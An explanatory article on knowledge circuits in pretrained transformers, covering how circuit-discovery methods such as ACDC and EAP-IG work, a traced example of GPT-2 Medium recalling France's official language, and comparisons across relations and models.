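# Knowledge circuits in pretrained transformers: how models recall facts, get them wrong, and respond to edits and examples

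## What a knowledge circuit is and how one is found

A knowledge circuit is a small part of a language model's internal computation that is enough, or nearly enough, to produce one piece of stored knowledge. Given the words "The official language of France is", a model such as GPT-2 continues with "French". The answer isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated which components of a model take part in this recall and how information passes between them. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside trained neural networks.

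Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, official language, French). The model must predict the object from the subject and relation. Yao and colleagues studied these predictions in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. All three are much smaller than current commercial systems but share their basic design, the transformer.

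### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2) a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process stores facts in the weights, without anyone entering them directly, because they improve the model's predictions.

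A transformer first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector has 1,024 entries and passes through 24 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Every component reads from this sum and adds its output to it, so the layers never overwrite the vector.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add to the stream. An attention head brings in information from earlier positions. It compares a "query" vector, computed at the current position, with a "key" vector at each position up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mix of "value" vectors from those positions. An MLP layer uses only the stream at the position it is updating, so information about "France" can reach the last word of the prompt only through attention heads. GPT-2 Medium has 16 heads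 and one MLP in each layer.

Written as an equation, with $R_l$ for the residual stream after layer $l$, $A_{l,j}$ for the output of head $j$ in that layer, $M_l$ for the output of its MLP and $I$ for the input embeddings:

$$R_l = R_{l-1} + \sum_j A_{l,j} + M_l, \qquad R_0 = I$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an output matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

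The equation makes circuits possible. Substituting it into itself, layer by layer, shows that the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all heads and MLPs so far. A head in layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium (counting from zero) takes in a sum of 239 terms: the embedding and 17 outputs from each of the 14 layers before it. Because the input is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and leave the other 238 in place.

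A transformer can be treated as a graph whose nodes are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge runs from one node to another wherever the first node's output is a term in the second's input. Each component feeds every later one, however many layers apart they are, except that heads in the same layer have no edges between them because they run in parallel. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations. Counted the same way, GPT-2 Medium has about 232,000. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out one particular behaviour, and a knowledge circuit is a circuit that predicts the object of a stored fact.

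### Where earlier work placed the facts

Before 2024 most research on factual recall looked for the place that holds a fact. MLP layers were the natural suspects, since they contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP has nearly the form of a lookup table:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

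Each row of the matrix $K$ is a key (unrelated to the keys in attention). The layer compares its input $x$ with every key and applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ to the results, which gives a coefficient for each key. Its output is the sum of the rows of $V$, called values, weighted by those coefficients. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and retrieved the training passages that activated each one most. Annotators recognised at least one pattern for every sampled key. A key in the lowest layer responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the highest layer responded to passages about television shows.

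Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went beyond patterns to look for individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a sentence. They scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the correct answer and kept the neurons that different phrasings of a fact had in common, about four per fact. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. That is a large effect for four neurons, but most of the answer's probability remained after they were set to zero, so something else in the model must support it.

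*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) is the best-known attempt to locate facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, three times on each prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, say "The Space Needle", so that the model tended not to give the correct answer, "Seattle". In the third, they kept the same noise but restored the internal value from the normal run at one position and one layer, to measure how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Replacing a value in one run with the value from another is called activation patching, and nearly all the methods below rely on some form of it.

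Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject when the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Their editing method ROME, which a later section explains, is based on this conclusion and rewrites a single MLP layer.

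Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the information travels. They blocked the last position of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of several layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, blocking the relation words reduced the answer's probability by 35 to 45%, with the damage greatest in relatively early layers. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%, in later ones. From this and further tests they described recall in three steps:

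1. Early MLP layers enrich the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. The relation passes to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick the right attribute out of the enriched subject.

They observed this type of extraction in about 70% of the predictions. Many of the heads involved store mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights, so they do more than move a finished answer from one place to another.

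By then, the storage view had been challenged. Researchers had often supported a claim about where a fact was stored by editing the model there and showing that its answer changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that such an edit does not show that the location was necessary, or even that it was the best one to edit. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar and found that it works there too. One neuron in BERT stood out for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Because the method locates grammatical number as readily as facts, it is hard to maintain that it detects knowledge in particular. They called the thesis an oversimplification at best and urged researchers to look beyond MLP weights, to attention and the structure of the layers. Where facts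 are stored may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLPs in GPT-style models, but reports that models based on Alibaba's Qwen store facts more in the attention modules.

### Why look at components together

Earlier accounts of fact storage put facts in the top layers of BERT, in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, or partly in the attention heads. Yao and colleagues argued that earlier work had treated the parts of a model as isolated blocks, and that editing methods based on this view generalised poorly, had side effects, and left models unable to use the new fact in further reasoning. They therefore set out to trace how heads, MLPs and embeddings work together.

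The residual sum gives some independent support for this. If every component reads the total of what came before, no single output needs to contain the answer. The key-value study found something similar inside individual MLP layers, where a typical input activated hundreds of keys at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it.

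Researchers had found circuits in language models before 2024, but the well-known ones were for tasks whose answer is already in the prompt. In one such task, which Hanna and colleagues also use, the prompt introduces Mary and John and ends at the word "to" in a sentence about John giving something, so the model only has to find the other name and copy it. A knowledge circuit has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt, so it must include whatever retrieves the fact from the weights.

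### Automated circuit discovery, step by step

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, through long series of experiments on individual components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated that search with an algorithm called ACDC (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). As a check, they ran it on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already identified all 68.

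Yao and colleagues used the ACDC software with a scoring rule suited to facts. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Write the model as a graph and sort the nodes, so that the search can start at the output and work back towards the input.
2. Take one edge and set what it carries to zero, leaving everything else as it was.
3. Run the model and measure how much the log-probability of the correct object falls.
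4. If the fall is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next edge and repeat on the reduced graph, until none remains untested.

The quantity in step 3 is the score of edge $e$:

$$S(e) = \log p(\text{object} \mid \text{full graph}) - \log p(\text{object} \mid e \text{ removed})$$

Suppose the model gives "French" a probability of 0.50. Removing one edge lowers it to 0.45, so that edge's score is log(0.50/0.45), or about 0.105. Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, and this edge is kept at all three. Removing another edge lowers the probability only to 0.498, which gives a score of about 0.004, so that edge is removed at all three. An edge whose removal lowers the probability to 0.494 scores about 0.012, so it is kept at 0.01 but removed at 0.02. Since the score is a difference of logarithms, it measures relative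 loss. At a threshold of 0.02, an edge is removed if losing it lowers the object's probability by less than about 2% of its starting value, whether that value was 0.5 or 0.005.

Small losses can add up in ACDC because each test measures the effect of removing one edge from the graph left by earlier deletions. At a threshold of 0.01, a hundred deletions that each lower the object's log probability by 0.009 would together cut its probability to about 41% of the original value. The finished circuit therefore needs its own test. The section on fourteen kinds of knowledge discusses whether such tests can be trusted.

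The order of testing can also affect the resulting circuit. Suppose two heads deliver the same information. Removing the first has little effect while the second is there, so the algorithm removes the first head's edge. The second head then becomes indispensable, and the circuit shows only one of the two. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting of the algorithm and report one case in which it changed their results.

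The score also depends on the direction of the change. If removing an edge makes the correct object more likely, $S(e)$ is negative, which is below any threshold, so the edge is always removed. A knowledge circuit therefore shows components that support the correct answer but tends to leave out those that suppress it. The original ACDC has a milder form of this problem. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution moves and so registers changes in either direction, yet it recovered the known "negative" heads of one circuit only at very small thresholds.

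The method is slow because it runs the model at least once for every edge. Yao and colleagues report one to two days of computation per relation on GPT-2 Medium.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Removing a contribution is called ablation, and the result depends on what the researcher puts in its place.

Yao and colleagues use zero ablation, which replaces the contribution with zeros. This is simple and needs no second prompt. But a component's output may contain a part that hardly varies between inputs, and later components have adapted to its presence. Removing this part too can push the model into a state that no real text would produce. A drop in performance may then reflect a general breakdown rather than lost information about France.

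Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across prompts and removes only what was specific to the current prompt.

Resample ablation takes the replacement values from a run on a different prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer this because the model produces each substituted value on some real input. The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment tests. If it is "The official language of Japan is", the substituted values still carry the relation, so the experiment tests mainly what depends on the subject. If it is about the capital of France, the experiment tests the relation instead. Replacing values with zeros provides no such contrast, and the resulting circuit can include components that the model needs for any sensible continuation.

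Ablating with zeros sometimes works better than ablating with resampled values. On two tiny transformers that researchers had built to run a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the true circuit perfectly with zeros but did badly with resampled values. It therefore seems safest to define a circuit relative to a model, a dataset, a metric and an ablation rule. Two studies that differ in these may find different circuits for the same fact.

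### Faster scores from gradients

Testing every edge separately becomes impractical in larger models. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. It needs one run on the original ("clean") prompt, one on a contrasting ("corrupted") prompt, and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of a loss with respect to every internal value. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ the estimate is:

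$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one, and $\nabla_v L$ the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. The formula estimates the change in the loss by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the slope of the loss at a single point.

EAP's estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose the loss depends on one number $z$, equals $-z$ up to $z = 1$, and stays at −1 after that. If $z$ is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, corruption raises the loss by 1, from −1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero and discards it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a study of knowledge editing, gives this saturation as the reason plain EAP often yields broken circuits that lack key intermediate nodes.

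Hanna and colleagues repaired the method with an older technique, integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues had also used to find knowledge neurons. The new version, EAP-IG, takes the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and averages:

$$S(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

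Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. In the toy case the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first lies on the slope, so the average gradient is −0.2 and the score is 0.6. This is a rough estimate of the true effect, which is 1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

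On GPT-2 Small, the repair clearly helped on factual prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of". Circuits from EAP-IG recovered more of the model's performance than circuits from EAP at every size, by at least 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the full model. On sentences testing subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP-IG had no clear advantage over EAP in the Mary-and-John task, where both gradient methods stalled near 0.6, while scores from real activation patching soon led to circuits above 0.8.

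*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tracked circuits throughout training, which required finding many of them, so it used EAP-IG for its speed. The study ranked all edges by absolute score and kept enough of the highest to reach more than 70% of the full model's performance. That took 8,000 edges in GPT-2 Small (about a quarter of the total) and 20,000 in GPT-2 Medium (a little under a tenth). These circuits are much larger than the 68-edge year-completion circuit. Ranking by absolute score also keeps strong edges that work against the answer, which the rule used by Yao and colleagues deletes, so the two studies' circuits contain different kinds of edges.

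### Reading what a component writes

Ablation shows that a component matters, but not what it contributes. To find that out, Yao and colleagues use the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020. It treats an intermediate value as if it were the final output. The researcher normalises a node's output, multiplies it by the model's output matrix, and looks at which tokens score highest. These tokens are often easy to interpret. When Geva and colleagues applied a similar projection to the representation of "Iron Man" late in GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The next section uses the logit lens to follow the rank of "French" from layer to layer for the France prompt.

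The lens relies on the middle of the model using the same coding as its end, which is doubtful in the early layers. In the 2020 key-value study, the tokens that MLP values favoured under this projection almost never matched the text that followed their keys' patterns in layers 1 to 10 of 16. Agreement began to rise at layer 11. One explanation the researchers offered is that the lower layers work in a different space. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own analysis. If "French" appears under the lens only at layer 17, the model may have retrieved the fact there, or it may have held the fact earlier in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. Even when the lens shows a legible token, later components may not use it, so a careful study pairs the lens with ablation.

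Another limit, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge, is that their graphs treat each MLP as a single node, though it contains thousands of neurons. Single neurons make poor nodes because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs instead use features from cross-layer transcoders, which researchers introduced in 2025. A cross-layer transcoder is a separately trained network that replaces the model's MLPs with a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at any moment and each of which can write to all later layers. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) describe the nodes of the graph for one prompt as the token embeddings, the active features, the output logits and "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct linear contribution of one node to another. Friedman and Song use a dictionary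 of 426,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The features come without labels, so someone must work out what each one means. The graph also describes a substitute for the model, and is accurate only as far as the error nodes are small. Researchers also dispute how much such learned dictionaries improve on the model's own units. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the gain is small for sparse autoencoders, a closely related type of dictionary.

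## One fact traced: the official language of France

Yao and colleagues use the prompt "The official language of France is" as the running example in their study of GPT-2 Medium. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the last token after every layer and recorded the rank and probability of "French". Its rank improves gradually through the early and middle layers. "French" is the top token after MLP 17, in the eighteenth of the model's 24 layers, and its probability grows from there.

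### From "France" to "French"

In the circuit, attention heads L14H13, L14H7 and L15H0 feed MLP 17. (L14H13 is head 13 in layer 14, both counted from zero.) L14H13 is a relation head. It attends from the last token to the words that state the relation, and its output under the logit lens consists of tokens such as "language" and "Language". L14H7 is a mover head, which attends to the subject, "France", and brings information about it to the last token. MLP 17 combines its inputs, and "French" becomes the top-ranked token. The relation head L18H14 and the mover head L20H6 then raise the probability of "French" further.

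L14H7 also has an edge straight to the output, so part of its contribution reaches the final scores without passing through MLP 17.

Tracing backwards from L14H7, Yao and colleagues found that its main input comes from L7H14, a relation head whose output includes names of languages, such as "Arabic". They hypothesize that L7H14 may switch the mover head on. This is mechanically plausible because what L7H14 writes at the last token can change the query L14H7 forms there seven layers later, and therefore where L14H7 attends. Confirming it would require removing L7H14 and checking whether L14H7 stops attending to "France". L7H14 also appears in the circuit for official currencies, so its signal probably isn't specific to language (the next section discusses heads that serve several relations).

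Yao and colleagues then removed heads from the circuit and looked at the ten most likely tokens. Without the mover head, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely, so the circuit still favoured languages but had lost the information that singles out France. Without the relation head, filler words such as "a" and "that" became more likely, which continue the sentence grammatically but don't answer it. This suggests that the mover head supplies information specific to the subject and the relation head supplies the type of answer.

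The result for the relation head is the weaker of the two. Filler words are common after "is", so a model might also produce them if zero ablation had disrupted it in some general way. The other result, a list of wrong languages, is much harder to explain as general damage.

Some heads attend to both the subject and the relation words. Yao and colleagues call these mixed heads and found that they usually behave like mover heads.

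### Does the mover head carry "France" or "French"?

The ablation shows that the mover head passes on information specific to France, but not what that information is. It could be the subject, "France", which a later MLP turns into "French", or it could be the answer itself.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found evidence that GPT-2 Medium carries the subject to the last position. They gave the model one worked example about the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. Under the logit lens, the last position represented "Poland" at layer 18, and the MLP in layer 19 changed this to "Warsaw". They saved that MLP's output as a vector to test whether it worked as a general instruction to find the capital. They then gave the model a repeating nonsense pattern, "table mug free China", and replaced the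 output of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. "Beijing" became the top prediction, although nothing in the pattern concerns capitals. Across countries, the correct capital moved from about tenth place to third on average and came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, identified heads that carry the country's name to the last position. They ran GPT-2 Small on 225 prompts about capitals and replaced each head's output with its average over the whole set, which removes the identity of the country. Heads L9H8 and L10H0 supported the correct answer most. Both attend mainly to the country's name, and the more they attend to it, the more strongly their output points towards that name's vector in the output matrix (correlations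 of 0.77 and 0.90). At the last position, the country is more probable than the capital until MLP 10 adds its output, after which the capital is more probable.

To explain how MLP 10 does this, Lv and colleagues approximated its output $m$ as a weighted sum of the layer's head outputs $a_h$ and the incoming stream $r$, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r$$

Let $u_X$ and $u_Y$ be the vectors that the output matrix uses to score the country and the capital. Within the plane that these two vectors span, $b$ points nearly along $u_Y - u_X$, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. Adding $b$ therefore moves the stream away from the country and towards the capital, whichever country it is. The same pattern appears at layer 27 of GPT-2 Large, with a similarity of 0.821.

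Geva and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. Studying GPT-2 XL, they recorded an extraction whenever the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. Attention layers did this in 68.2% of queries and MLPs in 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the figure for attention to about 30%. The answer's average rank in the subject's representation was about 1,000 at extraction, so the heads were not just copying a word that already stood out.

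Yao and colleagues favor the extraction explanation for the France prompt. The output of L14H7 already contains "French", and its direct edge contributes significantly to the final score. They also find that the probability of "France" at the last token is close to zero across the layers. If the head were moving the subject to that position, we would expect "France" to appear there, as "Poland" did for Merullo and colleagues.

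That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the softmax exaggerates small differences between scores. A vector can therefore contain a usable trace of "France" and still give the word almost no probability. When Lv and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of MLP 10, for example, it gave both the country and the capital a probability of zero, even though this output reverses their order. Finding "French" in the output of L14H7 is better evidence, especially because the direct edge survived the ablation test.

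The choice of facts probably explains part of the disagreement. Merullo and colleagues found their mechanism only in one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. French is the official language of many countries, so by their account the France prompt may not use that mechanism. The two accounts are also compatible, because L9H8, the main head that carries the subject in GPT-2 Small, also extracts some answers. Its top output tokens include correct capitals even when its only input is the embedding of the country's name.

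A sharper test would move only the output of L14H7 from the France prompt into a prompt about the capital of Germany. "Paris" should become more likely if the head carries the subject, and "French" should become more likely if it extracts the answer.

Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer of GPT-2 Small lowers the probability of the correct capital. Attention heads in that layer add frequent words such as "and", and the MLP pushes the residual stream towards an average token. Cancelling both effects raised the correct capital's probability from 5.53% to 25.93%. The France circuit could not have shown this, because Yao and colleagues' search would leave out components that work against the answer.

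### Gradual recall in GPT-2, sudden recall in TinyLlama

Yao and colleagues also averaged the rank of the correct object over many facts. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, the average rank improves gradually through the layers, and heads and MLPs in many layers contribute. In TinyLlama, it improves sharply within a few later layers, and fewer heads show a specialised role. In TinyLlama's circuit for the prompt "The mother tongue of Thierry Mugler is", heads such as L15H3 and L17H19 write the answer, "French".

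They suggest that the models' differing capacity for knowledge may be responsible, and say that this needs more work. The measurement could also be responsible, because the logit lens used for these curves can miss an answer in the middle layers, making a gradual build-up look late and sudden. Two model families are also too few to separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training data. The Qwen-based models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* are another reason not to generalise from GPT-2.

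### Several weak contributions that add up

Ablating the mover head left a list of plausible languages without the right one at the top. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) offer an explanation in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. They claim that the model adds up several independent contributions, each of which favours the correct answer but may be too weak or too unspecific to produce it alone.

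They illustrate the idea with a model that must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could add 1 point if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. The number 12 then scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 both score −0.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither test can identify them alone.

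To separate the contributions, Chughtai and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the output matrix and split the result by the tokens the head read from. They call a head a subject head if the subject contributes more than ten times as much to the head's support for the answer as the relation words do. A relation head has the reverse ratio, and heads in between are mixed heads.

Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the last position behave much like relation heads and don't single out the correct answer.

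The runners-up support this. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model's top three tokens are "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". Only France is both a country and connected to the tower, since Belgium has no connection to it and Paris is a city.

After setting aside several components that suppress the answer, Chughtai and colleagues attributed 18% of the correct answer's score to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLPs. They also cut each group's direct path to the output. For the country prompts, the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability) started at 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. Cutting the relation heads' paths raised the loss by 710%, equivalent to a probability below 2%. The increase was 375% for the mixed heads, 250% for the subject heads and 207% for the MLPs. Which group matters most depends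 on the relation. For the sports that athletes play, cutting the subject heads' paths raised the loss by only 17%, compared with 483% for the MLPs.

The additive account predicts the result of removing the mover head from the France circuit, since the relation side still promotes languages in general. It predicts the result of removing the relation head less well. If the subject side worked independently, words connected with France, such as "Paris", should rise when that head is removed, but Yao and colleagues saw filler words. The prompts may explain this, because "is" allows many continuations and "in the country of" very few. The interventions also differ, since Chughtai and colleagues cut only the direct path to the output, whereas removing L14H13 from the circuit also cuts off its signal to MLP 17.

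The researchers call the boundaries between their types of head somewhat arbitrary, and the types blur further in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, head L26H6 attends only to the relation words but promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked the relation words from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for everyone, so information about the athlete had reached the relation words before the head read them. A head's attention pattern shows which position it reads from, but that position may already hold information from elsewhere in the prompt.

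### The relation takes effect before the subject

Geva and colleagues found that information from the relation words reaches the last position before information from the subject. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured this delay in four newer models using eight families of prompts, including capitals, past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols. One family, "The official language of X is", has 33 prompts.

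Agarwal used activation patching, copying the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another at every second layer and checking whether the output changed. To test the relation, he copied the state from the France language prompt into the France capital prompt and counted "French" as a success. To test the subject, he copied the state from the Japan capital prompt into the France capital prompt and counted "Tokyo" as a success. He recorded the first layer where the success rate exceeded 40% and remained above 40% at the next tested layer.

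| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The relation also came first in every model with thresholds of 20%, 30% and 50%, although the gap varied from 4 to 20 layers.

In the relation test, the copied state might already contain the finished answer "French". To check, Agarwal copied the state from the Japan language prompt into the France capital prompt. The model would then output "Japanese" if the state contained a finished answer and "French" if it contained only the relation. At the layer where the relation transferred best, models applied the copied relation to the subject of the receiving prompt in 79 to 86% of cases and gave the other prompt's answer in at most 11%. The middle-layer state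 thus contains something close to "name the language", without specifying the country.

The delay doesn't mean the model is slow to process the subject. When Agarwal copied the state at the subject's position, the answer changed in 90 to 100% of cases in the early layers, while copying at the last token changed it in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed. A state patched in early at the last token can be overridden, because the heads that read the subject run later and can still fetch "France" from its position. Success at the last token in the final layers is less informative, because there even a state from an unrelated prompt usually produces that prompt's answer.

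This order makes Yao and colleagues' hypothesis about L7H14 more plausible. If L7H14 brings the relation to the last token and L14H7 fetches the subject's information seven layers later, the gap is 29% of the model's depth, just below the 31 to 44% that Agarwal found. But Agarwal did not locate individual heads or test GPT-2 Medium. The France circuit also doesn't divide neatly into two stages, since L14H13 works in the same layer as the mover head and L18H14 works later still. His experiments also don't settle what the mover head carries, because a late state from the Japan language prompt would produce "Japanese" whether it held the finished answer or the word "Japan" together with the relation.

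### Facts that depend on the year

Unlike France's official language, the team Cristiano Ronaldo played for depends on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) investigated how models use a year to select among several stored answers. The study tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", each preceded by five worked examples. It included only facts for which a model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers.

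Blocking the subject's tokens from attending to the year in early to middle layers damaged the answer, as did blocking the last token from attending to it in the middle and later layers. Niwa and colleagues call these paths the subject-mediated route and the direct route, respectively. Blocking the relation words from attending to the year had little effect.

On the subject-mediated route, the representation of the subject changes with the year. When the researchers copied the state at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the score for the copied year's answer rose, the score for the original year's answer fell, and the scores for other years' answers barely moved. Adding the average difference between the two years' states, calculated from other subjects, reproduced at most a quarter of the effect, so the state is closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" than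 to "Ronaldo" plus a general marker for 2010.

Attention heads then read this state, and the relation determines which heads read it most. Niwa and colleagues selected the heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed, and removed only what those heads carried from the subject to the last token. This changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67% of prompts. Removing comparable contributions from randomly chosen heads changed it in 8 to 12%.

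The direct route depends on MLPs. The researchers took the signal that the last token reads from one year and added it to a run with a different year. The response of the MLPs at the last position closed 37 to 49% of the gap between the two runs' preferences. With those MLPs frozen, the signal closed at most 1%. On this route, attention heads carry the year, and the upper MLPs have to turn it into an answer. Lv and colleagues described a similar process for capitals, in which the heads carry a country. The subject-mediated route looks more like extraction. Both patterns can contribute to one prediction, so a single account of what attention carries is less likely to hold for every fact.

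The effects of the two routes also roughly add, as Chughtai and colleagues would expect. Niwa and colleagues measured how much each route alone raised the correct answer's score relative to that of a competing year's answer. In three models, the sum of the two gains was within 5% of the gain with both routes open, and in the fourth it was 7% lower. Both routes helped in 73 to 82% of the prompts where at least one did. Together they accounted for 69 to 90% of the year's total effect, so some of the information takes other paths.

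How much each route contributes depends on the relation. The subject-mediated route supplied 64 to 75% of the gain for political and other positions a person held, but only 20 to 46% for sports teams. The subject can absorb the year only if the year comes first, so this route would not work in prompts with the year after the subject. Niwa and colleagues tested no such prompts.

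## Fourteen kinds of knowledge compared

The France circuit covers a single fact, so we can't tell from it whether other facts use the same components. Yao and colleagues also built circuits in GPT-2 Medium for fourteen relations, using many facts for each, and tested whether each relation's circuit works for facts that weren't used to build it.

The relations come from a dataset that Hernandez and colleagues compiled to study how models represent relations. It contains 47 relations and about 11,000 facts in four categories. Factual relations include the country a landmark is in, commonsense relations include the colour of a fruit's inside, and linguistic relations include the opposite of an adjective. The fourth category, bias, consists of stereotyped associations, such as the religion people associate with a first name or the gender they expect in an occupation. A "correct" answer in this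 category means only that the model reproduces the association.

The measure throughout is Hit@10, the share of facts whose object is among the ten tokens the model ranks highest. For $N$ facts with objects $o_i$:

$$\text{Hit@10} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{rank}(o_i) \le 10\right]$$

For each relation, Yao and colleagues selected facts that the model got right by this measure with no worked examples in the prompt. They ran ACDC on these "building facts" and kept the edges whose removal hurt the answers. They set every other edge to zero and measured Hit@10 again on the building facts and on an equal number of test facts.

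| Relation | Edges in circuit | Circuit, building facts | Full model, test facts | Circuit, test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and antonym | 573 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| First letter of word | 432 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Last letter of word | 230 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Object and superclass | 102 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Work location | 422 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
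| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark and country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country and language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person and native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Name and religion | 423 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Occupation and age | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
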